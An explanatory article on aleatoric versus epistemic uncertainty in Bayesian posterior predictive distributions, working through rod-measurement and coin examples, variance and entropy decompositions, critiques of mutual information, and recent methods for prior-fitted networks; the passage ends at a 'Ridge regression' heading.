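# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the posterior predictive distribution: what noise, data and the prior each contribute

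## Data, noise and the posterior predictive distribution

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior predictive distribution is a probability distribution over the values a new outcome might take, given the outcomes observed so far. The wider it is, the less certain the forecast. Part of the width is due to aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty: outcomes vary, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how they arise could give only probabilities. The rest is due to epistemic uncertainty, which arises because a finite set of data leaves the forecaster partly ignorant of the process that produced it.

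### Measuring a rod

Suppose someone measures a metal rod of fixed length θ with an imperfect instrument. Each reading is θ plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The rod, the instrument and the randomness of the errors form the data-generating process, the process in the world that produces the observations. The noise level is the variance of an outcome around its expected value for someone who knows the process fully; here, it is σ². Assume for now that the person measuring knows σ², perhaps from the instrument's manual, but not θ.

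Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes the person's beliefs about the unknown parameter before any data come in. Here the prior on θ is Gaussian with mean μ0 and variance τ². The mean μ0 is the best guess at the rod's length, and τ² expresses how far off that guess might be. So τ² describes one person's knowledge of a fixed length, unlike the noise level σ², which is a property of the instrument and would be the same whoever used it.

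The person then takes n readings, y₁ to yₙ. The likelihood is the probability (strictly, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) that the model gives to those readings for each possible value of θ. This is where the assumed noise level enters the inference. A reading of 103 mm is overwhelming evidence against a length of 100 mm if the standard deviation σ is half a millimetre, and almost no evidence against it if σ is 10 mm. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every value of θ and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

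p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p(θ) × p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ)

The result is the posterior, the distribution over θ given the data. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021), a widely used survey, interprets the posterior as the learner's state of knowledge. On this reading, the learner has less epistemic uncertainty when the posterior's probability is concentrated in a smaller region.

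A Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise produce a Gaussian posterior. Suppose μ0 is 100 mm, σ² and τ² are both 4 mm², and the first reading is 103 mm. The prior guess and the reading are equally reliable, so the posterior mean is halfway between them, at 101.5 mm. The posterior variance is 2 mm², half the variance from either source alone.

### From the posterior to a prediction

The person now wants to predict the next reading, y_new. If θ were known, the likelihood alone would give the answer. Since it is not, the prediction has to allow for every length that the data leave open:

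p(y_new | y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y_new | θ) p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) dθ

The integral averages the distributions of readings that a rod would give at each possible length θ, weighting each distribution by the posterior probability of that length. This average differs from the prediction for an average θ, and the difference matters whenever the posterior has appreciable width.

The next reading of the rod can differ from 101.5 mm because the instrument has measurement error (variance 4 mm²) and because the rod's true length may differ from 101.5 mm (variance 2 mm²). The new measurement error is independent of the error in the estimated length, so the variances add. The posterior predictive distribution is Gaussian with mean 101.5 mm and variance 6 mm².

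A common shortcut skips the integral and puts the single best estimate of θ into the likelihood. This gives a Gaussian with the same mean as the full posterior predictive distribution but a variance of only 4 mm², which includes the instrument's error but not the uncertainty about θ. The shortcut's 95% interval reaches 3.9 mm either side of 101.5 mm, but under the full distribution the next reading has only an 89% chance of landing inside it. The full distribution's 95% interval reaches 4.8 mm either side. The error is worse in the tails. The chance of a reading more than 6 mm from the centre is about 3 in 1,000 under the shortcut and about 14 in 1,000 under the full calculation. After a hundred readings the posterior variance would be about 0.04 mm², and the two methods would give almost the same predictions.

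### A coin of unknown bias

The rod is a convenient example because σ² and θ are separate numbers, so a better instrument lowers the noise without changing the rod. Many processes lack this separation, and the simplest is a coin toss. Let θ now be the probability of heads, and score heads as 1 and tails as 0. The expected score is θ and its variance is θ(1 − θ), which is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.09 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and zero for a coin with two heads. A coin's noise can't change unless its mean does, so anyone who is unsure of the bias is also unsure of the noise level, and a prior over the bias is automatically a prior over the noise level.

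The forecast for a single coin toss also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a person who is certain that a coin is fair with a person who regards every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 1/2, because the predictive integral averages over the possible biases. After seeing one head, the first person still gives heads a probability of 1/2, while the second raises it to 2/3. So even before any toss, the first person gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, and the second gives it 1/3.

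Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*, from a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, retells a similar coin example that Pierre-Simon Laplace used two centuries ago. The coin is biased in an unknown direction. Someone who takes probability to be a degree of belief will put heads at 1/2, having no reason to favour either side. Someone who takes it to be a property of the coin can say only that it is not 1/2. The two answers are compatible because, in the notation used here, the first is the posterior predictive probability of heads and the second is a statement about θ.

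### Where the two terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, which relates to dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, as TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* explains. The two meanings of probability that these words mark are about as old as its mathematics. The philosopher Ian Hacking placed the birth of probability in the decade around 1660, in *Duality* (2006), a chapter of *The Emergence of Probability*, which was first published in 1975. Both meanings appear in Blaise Pascal's work from that period. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, point out that Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, where the outcome would differ from one playing to the next. Soon afterwards Pascal framed belief in God as a wager on a fact that either holds or does not. Hacking called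 probability "Janus-faced" because of this double meaning, and used the words "aleatoric" and "epistemological" for the two faces.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" came to machine learning from risk engineering. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) traces them through two special issues of the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, in 1996 and 2004. In 1996 Stephen Hora examined what the distinction means in practice for interviews with experts, where an analyst can ask for the chance of an event under stated conditions and then, separately, how sure the expert is of those conditions. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, cites Hora's work in its guidance on consulting experts and warns that how analysts separate the two kinds of uncertainty can strongly influence the assessment that follows.

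Engineers also found quite early that the boundary moves. A panel of the US National Academies ran into this when it reviewed a method for estimating earthquake hazard, in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. An analyst studying a site in the eastern United States can model earthquakes as striking at random across a region. Another analyst can model the same earthquakes as coming from faults whose number, position and state of stress nobody knows. Their total uncertainty about future earthquakes comes out about the same, but the analyst with the faults reports far more of it as epistemic. The panel added that a rational person should bet on a coin in the same way before the toss, when the uncertainty is all aleatoric, and after it, when the coin lies covered and the same amount of uncertainty is all epistemic. (People do not in fact behave like this. Fox and Ulkumen cite an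 experiment in which participants preferred guessing the roll of a die before the throw to guessing it afterwards.)

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, therefore define the terms pragmatically. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The label thus depends on the modeller's judgement about a particular model and project, and the same uncertainty can be labelled differently when the model changes. Structural engineers still build on the paper. Li and colleagues, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, call it seminal and use wind loads on a building to show how the two kinds occur together. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain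 and improves with more data.

A few machine learning researchers were using these terms by the early 2010s, but the terms spread widely after Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied them to neural networks that interpret images. They define aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the network's parameters, which can be "explained away given enough data". Their approximate formula for the variance of a prediction has the same form as the calculation for the rod. It adds the noise level σ² to the spread among the predictions of the networks that the data leave plausible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the distinction by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail".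 A person might be 50–50 on both questions, but could settle only the second by checking a dictionary.

It has since become common to define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can reduce, but this definition is contested. If a model is too simple for the process it describes, some of its error will remain however much data is collected. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) documents disagreement among researchers about whether to call that error aleatoric or epistemic. Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and argue that the popular usage is incoherent because it applies each term to several different mathematical quantities.

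A definition in terms of the model's parameters is narrower and easier to calculate with. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of the predictive uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew the parameters exactly, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from not knowing them. For the rod, the aleatoric part comes from the instrument's error and the epistemic part from doubt about the rod's length. This definition leaves open whether more data always remove the epistemic part.

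### Entropy and mutual information

Variance is a natural measure of uncertainty for lengths. It suits outcomes such as "cat", "dog" and "fox" less well, since they have no numerical spacing, and researchers who work with categories mostly use entropy. The entropy of a distribution is

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the largest possible value for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325 nats, and a two-headed coin has none.

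Entropies of independent outcomes add, so a record of n fair coin tosses has an entropy of n ln 2. Bickford Smith and colleagues use this to distinguish the entropy of the record from uncertainty about the coin's bias, which is easily confused with it. As the number of tosses grows, the entropy of the record increases without limit, while a person using the record to estimate the bias becomes less uncertain about it.

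For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum in the definition of entropy. A Gaussian with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe v), whatever its mean. Continuous entropy changes with the unit of measurement and can be negative, so only differences between entropies are easy to interpret.

Mutual information is such a difference, namely the expected fall in the entropy of one quantity from learning another. For example, a box holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and is about to toss it. A forecaster who doesn't know which coin it is gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the entropy of the toss is 0.693 nats. Learning which coin it is would reduce that entropy to 0.325 nats in either case. The mutual information between coin and toss is therefore 0.368 nats.

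One toss removes 0.368 nats of uncertainty about the coin, exactly as much as knowing the coin would remove about the toss. Before the toss, the forecaster's uncertainty about which coin came out of the box is 0.693 nats. If the coin lands heads, the odds become nine to one in favour of the heads-prone coin, and the entropy falls to 0.325 nats. If it lands tails, the odds become nine to one in favour of the other coin, and the entropy falls by the same amount.

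In each of the four situations below, the forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the entropy of the next toss is 0.693 nats.

| What the forecaster knows | Expected entropy of the toss once the bias is known (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.693 | 0 |
| Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| The bias is 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances | 0.325 | 0.368 |
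| The coin has two heads or two tails, with equal chances | 0 | 0.693 |

Mutual information between the parameters and the outcome is the usual entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty, and the table suggests why. It is zero when the forecaster has nothing more to learn about the coin, and it equals the whole entropy of the toss when knowing which coin it is would determine the result. Wimmer and colleagues, whose position ICLR Blogposts contrasts with the standard one, object to how this measure orders the cases in between. They want a measure that falls as the set of plausible models shrinks. They would assign the last row almost no epistemic uncertainty, because only two candidates are left, and would give the highest value to the coin whose bias could be anything.

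## Splitting a prediction's uncertainty into two parts

The rod's predictive variance of 6 mm² was the sum of 4 mm² from instrument error and 2 mm² from uncertainty about the length. The variance splits this way in any model whose outcomes have a finite variance, even if the noise depends on the unknown parameter, as it does for the coin.

Write m(θ) for the expected outcome when the parameter is θ, and m̄ for the average of m(θ) over the posterior, which is also the centre of the prediction. A new outcome y misses that centre by

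y − m̄ = (y − m(θ)) + (m(θ) − m̄).

Now square both sides and average over the noise and the posterior. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because at any fixed θ the outcomes have mean m(θ). The two squares that remain give the law of total variance:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ]).

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the noise variance averaged over the posterior distribution of the parameters. The second, the epistemic part, is the variance of the expected outcome over the same distribution.

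A similar step with logarithms splits the entropy. If p(y) is the predictive probability of an outcome and p(y | θ) is its probability for a given parameter, then

−ln p(y) = −ln p(y | θ) + ln [p(y | θ) / p(y)].

Averaging over y and θ turns the left side into the entropy of the prediction. On the right, the first term becomes the entropy that a forecaster would expect to face after learning θ, and the second becomes the mutual information:

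H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ).

Few real models allow exact averages over the posterior. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes the usual approximation, which uses an ensemble of separately trained models in place of the posterior. The entropy of the models' average prediction estimates the total uncertainty, the average of the entropies of their individual predictions estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference estimates the epistemic part.

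### A loss for each split

Each split corresponds to a way of scoring a forecaster's errors. Suppose the forecaster names a number and is scored by squared error. The predictive mean minimizes the expected squared error, and the minimum is the predictive variance. If the forecaster learned θ first, they would name m(θ) instead, and their expected squared error would be Var(y | θ). The epistemic part is the average reduction in expected squared error from learning θ, and the aleatoric part is the average squared error that remains.

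Under log loss, the forecaster states probabilities and the loss is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. The expected loss is then the entropy, and learning θ reduces it by the mutual information. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, prove that the variance split and the entropy split for categories are the same identity, a generalised law of total variance, applied to squared error and log loss respectively. For the rod, learning the length would cut the expected squared error from 6 mm² to 4 mm². The entropy would fall by ½ ln(6/4), or 0.203 nats, and this figure would be the same if the measurements were in inches.

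The choice of loss matters in practice when outcomes have an order but no natural spacing, such as credit ratings of poor, fair, good, very good and excellent. A forecast split equally between "poor" and "fair" has the same entropy as one split equally between "poor" and "excellent". If the ratings are numbered from 1 to 5, the two forecasts have variances of 0.25 and 4. This seems closer to what a lender would want, but Haas and Hüllermeier point out that the numbering assumes equal distances between neighbouring ratings.

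Both parts come entirely from the model's own probabilities, so a model can have little uncertainty of either kind and still be wrong. The full formula in Alamri and colleagues has a third term for the distance between the average prediction and the true distribution of outcomes. Computing this term generally requires knowing that distribution.

### Two beliefs about a coin

Beta distributions are the standard way to represent beliefs about a coin's bias. Beta(1, 1) spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1. Each head adds one to the first number and each tail adds one to the second, so Beta(1000, 1000) is the belief of someone who started with Beta(1, 1) and saw 999 heads and 999 tails.

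| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1000, 1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric part of the variance | 0.1667 | 0.2499 |
| Epistemic part of the variance | 0.0833 | 0.0001 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy after learning the bias (nats) | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.193 | 0.00025 |
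| Probability that the next two tosses agree | 0.667 | 0.50025 |

Like the two forecasters in the earlier coin example, these two people differ only in their forecasts for more than one toss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that epistemic uncertainty is "averaged out" in a forecast for a single toss.

Two tosses of a coin with bias θ agree with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². Averaged over a uniform distribution for θ, this is 2/3. Averaged over Beta(1000, 1000), it is barely above 1/2. Uncertainty about the bias makes the tosses more likely to agree because the same bias affects both. In any model where outcomes are independent once θ is fixed, the covariance between two future outcomes equals Var(E[y | θ]), the epistemic part of the variance. For the rod, the covariance between the next two readings is 2 mm².

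The gap grows as runs get longer. In an example from *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), one agent believes that a coin lands heads two times in three. Another believes that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives "always heads" a probability of 2/3. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss. But the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second still gives it 1/3.

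*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the idea to a classifier that gives two labels for an image equal probability. If learning one person's label for the image would change the forecast of the next person's label, more data can resolve the uncertainty. Otherwise, the image is ambiguous. For this reason, the benchmark in *The Neural Testbed* (2021) scores methods on their joint predictions of ten outcomes as well as their predictions of one, and it finds clear differences between methods in the joint scores.

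A theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti shows how much joint predictions contain. Call an unending sequence of tosses exchangeable if the forecaster's probability for any finite run depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, and not on their order. Then there is exactly one distribution π over the bias for which, for every run with h heads and t tails,

P(run) = ∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ π(dθ).

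A forecaster who never mentions a parameter, and only states joint probabilities that don't depend on order, therefore behaves like a Bayesian with prior π over θ, the long-run frequency of heads. The theorem also links degrees of belief to chances. *It's all in your head* (2026) gives the example of a computer program whose outputs someone regards as exchangeable. If that person knows only that a 1 appears with long-run frequency f, their probability of a 1 on the next run must be f.

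The theorem also implies that the two splits need different amounts of the joint prediction. A forecast for one toss determines only the mean of θ. A forecast for two tosses also determines the variance of θ, which is enough for the variance split but not for the entropy split. For example, someone who thinks the bias is either 0.21 or 0.79, with equal chances, also expects two tosses to agree with probability 2/3, but the mutual information is then 0.177 nats instead of 0.193. Forecasts for runs of every length determine the whole distribution over θ, and therefore both splits.

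### One forecast fits many splits

Some recent neural networks produce only the forecast. Prior-fitted networks, for example, train on many artificial datasets and then turn a new dataset into an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single pass, without computing a posterior. Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Decoupled PFNs*, prove that even an exactly correct forecast of this kind doesn't determine how its uncertainty splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

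Suppose the forecast is Gaussian with mean m and variance s². For any number a between 0 and s², the same forecast results from adding a Gaussian signal with mean m and variance a to independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance s² − a. The forecast for the rod, with its variance of 6 mm², therefore fits 2 mm² of doubt about the signal and 4 mm² of noise, but it fits 5.9 mm² of doubt and 0.1 mm² of noise equally well.

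The proof is elementary and covers a single forecast at a single input. Bergna and colleagues say that further assumptions, or structure shared across inputs, could still determine the split. The proof matters for these networks because their training objective rewards accurate forecasts of noisy outcomes, and two networks with different internal splits can score equally well.

The split matters for any procedure that chooses where to measure next. A procedure that seeks high total variance may repeatedly choose inputs where the measurements are merely noisy, and so gain little information. The proposed remedy relies on artificial training data. The program that generates each dataset draws a clean function f(x) and a noise variance σ²(x) before adding the noise, so it can supply both as extra training labels. The network has one output for the distribution of the clean value and another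 for the noise variance, and combines them into a forecast of the noisy outcome. After training, the network receives only ordinary noisy data.

The noise output is trained on squared errors in the logarithm of the variance, so its ideal value is the geometric mean of the noise variance. The aleatoric term in the law of total variance is the arithmetic mean instead. If the noise variance were equally likely to be 1 or 16, the ideal output would be 4, but the aleatoric term would be 8.5.

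Bergna and colleagues modified two existing networks for tabular data, TabICL and TabPFN, and compared each with a counterpart trained on the same artificial tasks without the extra labels. The first test used the networks to tune the settings of other machine learning models on eight problems, most of them deliberately noisy, with 100 evaluations per run. Among eight methods, the modified TabICL had the best average rank, 2.50, against 3.62 for its counterpart. It found better settings than its counterpart on five of the eight problems. The modified TabPFN did so on only four, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

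On five standard test functions, the modified TabPFN ranked first at 2.60 and its counterpart second at 2.80. In a third test, the networks selected 1,024 extra data points to label in each of five regression datasets. The modified versions had lower final error in seven of ten comparisons, mostly by about 1% or less. The results support using the epistemic part where noise is heavy, though the advantage is modest elsewhere.

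### Reading the split from successive updates

A network of this kind gives a new forecast when an outcome is added to its dataset. Combining its forecast for one outcome with its forecast for a second, given the first, produces a joint prediction for both. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty without retraining the network. The method applies to "Bayes-filtered transformers", which are transformers (the architecture behind most language models) that learn to approximate a posterior predictive distribution from sequences drawn from a prior. This class includes prior-fitted networks.

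For a coin, let gₖ be the predicted probability of heads after k tosses, and let Δₖ = gₖ − gₖ₋₁ be the change caused by toss k. The method computes

Vₙ = (1/n) Σ k² Δₖ²,

summing over the n tosses seen so far, and approximates the posterior of θ by a Gaussian with mean gₙ and variance Vₙ/n. That variance is the epistemic part. Subtracting it from the total variance of the forecast leaves the aleatoric part.

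The exact forecasts under Beta(1, 1) show why this works. There, gₖ is (heads + 1)/(k + 2), so Δₖ = (yₖ − gₖ₋₁)/(k + 2), where yₖ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Dividing by k + 2 makes later tosses generally move the forecast less. Multiplying Δₖ by k roughly cancels that division and leaves the forecast error on toss k. The squares of those errors average about θ(1 − θ), so Vₙ/n is about θ(1 − θ)/n, which is approximately the posterior variance when n is large. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, this is about 0.0025, and the exact posterior variance after 50 heads and 50 tails is 0.0024.

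Fortini and colleagues trained a small transformer on coin sequences, and after 200 tosses their Gaussian closely matched the exact posterior. They then applied the method to TabPFN on artificial problems with ten input variables and known true probabilities. Over 50 repetitions, they counted how often their 95% bands contained those probabilities.

| Process and number of data points | Share of individual true values inside the band | Share of runs with every true value inside |
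|---|---|---|
| Linear, 200 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Linear, 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dependent, 200 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Dependent, 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Poisson, 200 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Poisson, 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

(The last column uses wider bands, meant to hold at all test points at once.) With 200 data points, the bands are too narrow on two of the three processes. With 1,000, they are mostly somewhat wider than necessary. On the Poisson process, the average width grew from 0.07 to 0.10 as the data increased, although epistemic uncertainty should have shrunk. The bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled data, covered 85% to 92% of individual values with 1,000 data points.

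The theory behind the method requires the forecasts to meet certain conditions on how they settle as data accumulate. Checks on the small coin transformers were consistent with these conditions, but Fortini and colleagues did not test them on TabPFN, and they assumed its rate of convergence. The formula also counts uncertainty as epistemic only to the extent that the forecast changes as data arrive. Far from its data, TabPFN falls back on a forecast close to uniform over the classes, and in two of the test problems the method labelled nearly all of that uncertainty aleatoric, though it could reasonably be called ignorance.

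### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

The arithmetic of the entropy split is undisputed, but in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question whether its two terms measure what their names suggest. They list properties that such measures should have and check whether the terms violate them.

Wimmer and colleagues' central example is a uniform distribution over a coin's bias. They want epistemic uncertainty to be highest for this distribution, because they take it to describe a person who knows nothing about the coin. But mutual information is highest for someone who is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and has therefore ruled out every bias in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the remaining hypotheses more than ignorance.

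They also object to the aleatoric term, which averages over the forecaster's belief and so changes when the belief does. Under the even spread it is 0.5 nats. As tosses accumulate, it will fall toward 0.325 if the coin lands heads nine times in ten and rise toward 0.693 if the coin is fair, though the coin never changes. Adding the two terms also looks doubtful, because if total and epistemic uncertainty both started at the same maximum, as Wimmer and colleagues think they should, the aleatoric term would have to be zero at the start, even though the coin may be noisy. They suggest reading the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on the true noise.

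Another complaint is that mutual information changes when a belief shifts without changing its width. Alamri and colleagues calculate that mutual information is 0.027 nats for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.030 nats for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, so the effect is real but small. The original critique gave the two values as 0.04 and 0.08 bits (one bit is 0.693 nats), but the second is nearly twice the correct value.

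One property on the list is that spreading out a belief without moving its mean should raise epistemic uncertainty, or at least not lower it. Replacing each bias θ in the even spread by 1 with probability θ, and by 0 otherwise, keeps the mean the same and spreads the belief as far as possible, to an equal mixture of 0 and 1. This two-headed-or-two-tailed belief must therefore have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as the even spread. If the property requires a strict rise, no measure can satisfy it and also peak at the even spread. Mutual information always rises when a belief spreads around a fixed mean. Wimmer and colleagues say that it breaks the spreading rule as well, but their example changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5.

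Wimmer and colleagues grant that a person with the two-point belief has substantial knowledge of the coin, but they don't require the belief's epistemic uncertainty to be near zero. Even the weaker version of the spreading rule excludes a value that low. In the ICLR Blogposts summary of the dispute, by contrast, the critics' properties put the value close to zero.

Later proposals mostly no longer place maximum epistemic uncertainty at the even spread. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) builds on the same list but places the maximum at an equal mixture of certain outcomes, which for a coin is the two-point belief. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compares three measures, including mutual information, and none peaks at the even spread. Variance doesn't either, since its epistemic part is 1/12 for the even spread and 1/4 for the two-point belief. The variance-based measures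 in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) do pass the sideways test.

Alamri and colleagues treat properties like these as constraints on the choice of loss. Sideways invariance holds only for squared error and its close relatives. Under log loss, a given difference in probability changes the loss more near 0 or 1 than near 1/2, so a belief of fixed width has more mutual information there, as a user who cares about log loss should expect. They share one doubt about the usual labels, since the formula for mutual information doesn't refer to collecting data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a case where mutual information stays at ln 2 however much ordinary data arrives, although one observation of another kind would remove it.

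Wimmer and colleagues also raise the possibility that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone who draws a coin from a box known to contain every bias in equal numbers has the same uniform distribution over the coin's bias as someone who knows nothing about the coin. Averaging over the biases makes good sense for the first person but less for the second. Hüllermeier, who co-authored the critique, still used the entropy split in the 2025 work with Haas, but noted the criticism.

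Part of the disagreement depends on how many tosses the forecaster cares about. For the two-headed-or-two-tailed coin, the first toss reveals the bias, so the mutual information between the bias and a run of tosses is 0.693 nats however long the run. For the even spread, it is 0.193 nats for one toss, 0.660 for six and 0.716 for seven, and it keeps growing without limit. The mutual information is therefore lower for the even spread than for the two-point belief for runs of up to six tosses, and higher for longer runs.

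## How the noise level moves the centre and width of a prediction

The rod is the simplest case of how noise alone affects a prediction, because changing the instrument does not change the rod's length.

### The Gaussian case step by step

Keep the rod's Gaussian prior (mean μ0, variance τ²) and its n readings with known noise variance σ². Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood is

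−(θ − μ0)² / (2τ²) − Σ (yᵢ − θ)² / (2σ²).

Both terms are quadratic in θ, so their sum is too, and a distribution whose logarithm is quadratic in this way is Gaussian. Multiplying out the squares leaves θ² with the coefficient −½(1/τ² + n/σ²). In the logarithm of any Gaussian density, that coefficient is −½ divided by the variance. Therefore

1 / (posterior variance) = 1/τ² + n/σ².

Statisticians call the reciprocal of a variance the precision. The prior contributes a precision of 1/τ², each reading adds 1/σ², and a noisier instrument adds less per reading. Turning the equation over gives

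posterior variance = σ²τ² / (σ² + nτ²).

The terms in θ itself locate the centre. With ȳ for the average of the readings, they put the posterior mean at

w μ0 + (1 − w) ȳ, where w = σ² / (σ² + nτ²).

The prior weight w is the share of the prior mean in the posterior mean. It is also the fraction of the prior variance τ² that remains, because the posterior variance equals wτ². If the prior mean still has 30% of the weight, 30% of the prior variance remains. When σ² is known, the posterior variance doesn't depend on the values of the readings, so ten readings close to the prior mean narrow the posterior exactly as much as ten readings far from it.

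Adding the noise of the new reading gives

predictive variance = σ² + σ²τ² / (σ² + nτ²).

For the rod (σ² = τ² = 4 mm², one reading), w is 1/2 and the predictive variance is 6 mm², as before.

Noise enters this formula twice, because it scatters the new outcome and makes each old one less informative. The same σ² usually plays both roles, but the two noise levels can differ if the instrument changes. Let τ = 1 and n = 10, and suppose the ten old readings came from an instrument with σ = 10 and the next will come from one with σ = 0.1. The posterior variance is 0.909 and the new noise adds only 0.01, so 98.9% of the predictive variance is epistemic. With the instruments swapped, the epistemic share is about 0.001%.

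### What the prior is worth

Dividing the top and bottom of w by τ² gives

w = k / (k + n), where k = σ²/τ².

The prior has the same effect on the posterior mean and variance as k = σ²/τ² extra readings whose average is μ0. In the rod example, the prior is equivalent to one reading. If the instrument's standard deviation were 10 mm instead of 2 mm, the same prior would be equivalent to 25 readings, and after ten real ones the prior guess would still have 71% of the weight. The prior counts for more because each reading is less informative, even though the person's prior beliefs about the rod are the same in both cases.

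Before any data arrive, the predictive variance has an aleatoric part, σ², and an epistemic part, τ². The prior counts as σ²/τ² observations, which is the ratio of these two parts. The same rule holds for a coin with a Beta prior if the average noise variance replaces σ². For Beta(1, 1) the two parts were 0.1667 and 0.0833, so the prior counts as 2 tosses. This agrees with the forecast after h heads in n tosses, (h + 1)/(n + 2), which gives the prior guess of 1/2 a weight of 2/(n + 2). By the same rule, Beta(1000, 1000) counts as 2,000 tosses.

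### Three noise levels compared

The table shows the forecast for the next reading at three noise levels, when the prior has μ0 = 0 and τ = 1 and the ten readings so far average 2.

| σ | Prior worth (observations) | Predicted mean | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Epistemic share of total | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.998 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 9.1% | 0.048 |
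| 1 | 1 | 1.818 | 1 | 0.091 | 8.3% | 0.044 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.182 | 100 | 0.909 | 0.9% | 0.005 |

From the top row to the bottom, the predicted mean moves from almost exactly the data's average to almost exactly the prior mean. The epistemic variance rises about 900-fold because noisier readings reduce the initial uncertainty less. It can't exceed the prior variance τ², which is 1 here, because uninformative data leave the prior unchanged. The aleatoric variance has no upper limit, so the epistemic share of the total falls. That share equals 1/(n + k + 1), so with ten readings it can't exceed 1/11, however precise the instrument is.

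A low epistemic share is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster knows θ well. In the bottom row, 99% of the predictive variance is aleatoric, even though the ten readings removed only 9% of the prior variance of θ.

As noise rises, the epistemic variance rises but the mutual information in the last column falls, although both are standard measures of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information here is ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + k)), and it falls because a very noisy reading would reveal little about θ even when θ is very uncertain. A researcher should use the posterior variance to judge how uncertain θ is, but might prefer mutual information when deciding whether another reading is worth taking.

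The importance of the shift in the mean depends on what is being forecast. At σ = 10, the 95% interval for the next reading extends 19.7 either side of the centre, so it makes little difference whether the centre is 0.182 or 2. In a forecast of the average of the next 1,000 readings, the noise largely cancels, leaving an aleatoric variance of 0.1. Uncertainty about θ affects all the readings alike, so the epistemic variance stays at 0.909. The epistemic share is then 90%, and the choice of prior mean largely determines the forecast.

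Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, a review for physicists, warn of a related confusion in terms. Physicists sometimes use "statistical" for both the randomness of single events and the error bar on a rate estimated from many events. They classify the error bar as epistemic because it concerns an estimate and shrinks as events accumulate. They classify uncertainty about parameters in general as epistemic, even though "its magnitude is modulated by the aleatoric noise in the observations". In the Gaussian model with a very vague prior, the error bar is σ/√n, which is proportional to the noise level σ.

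### Ridge regression

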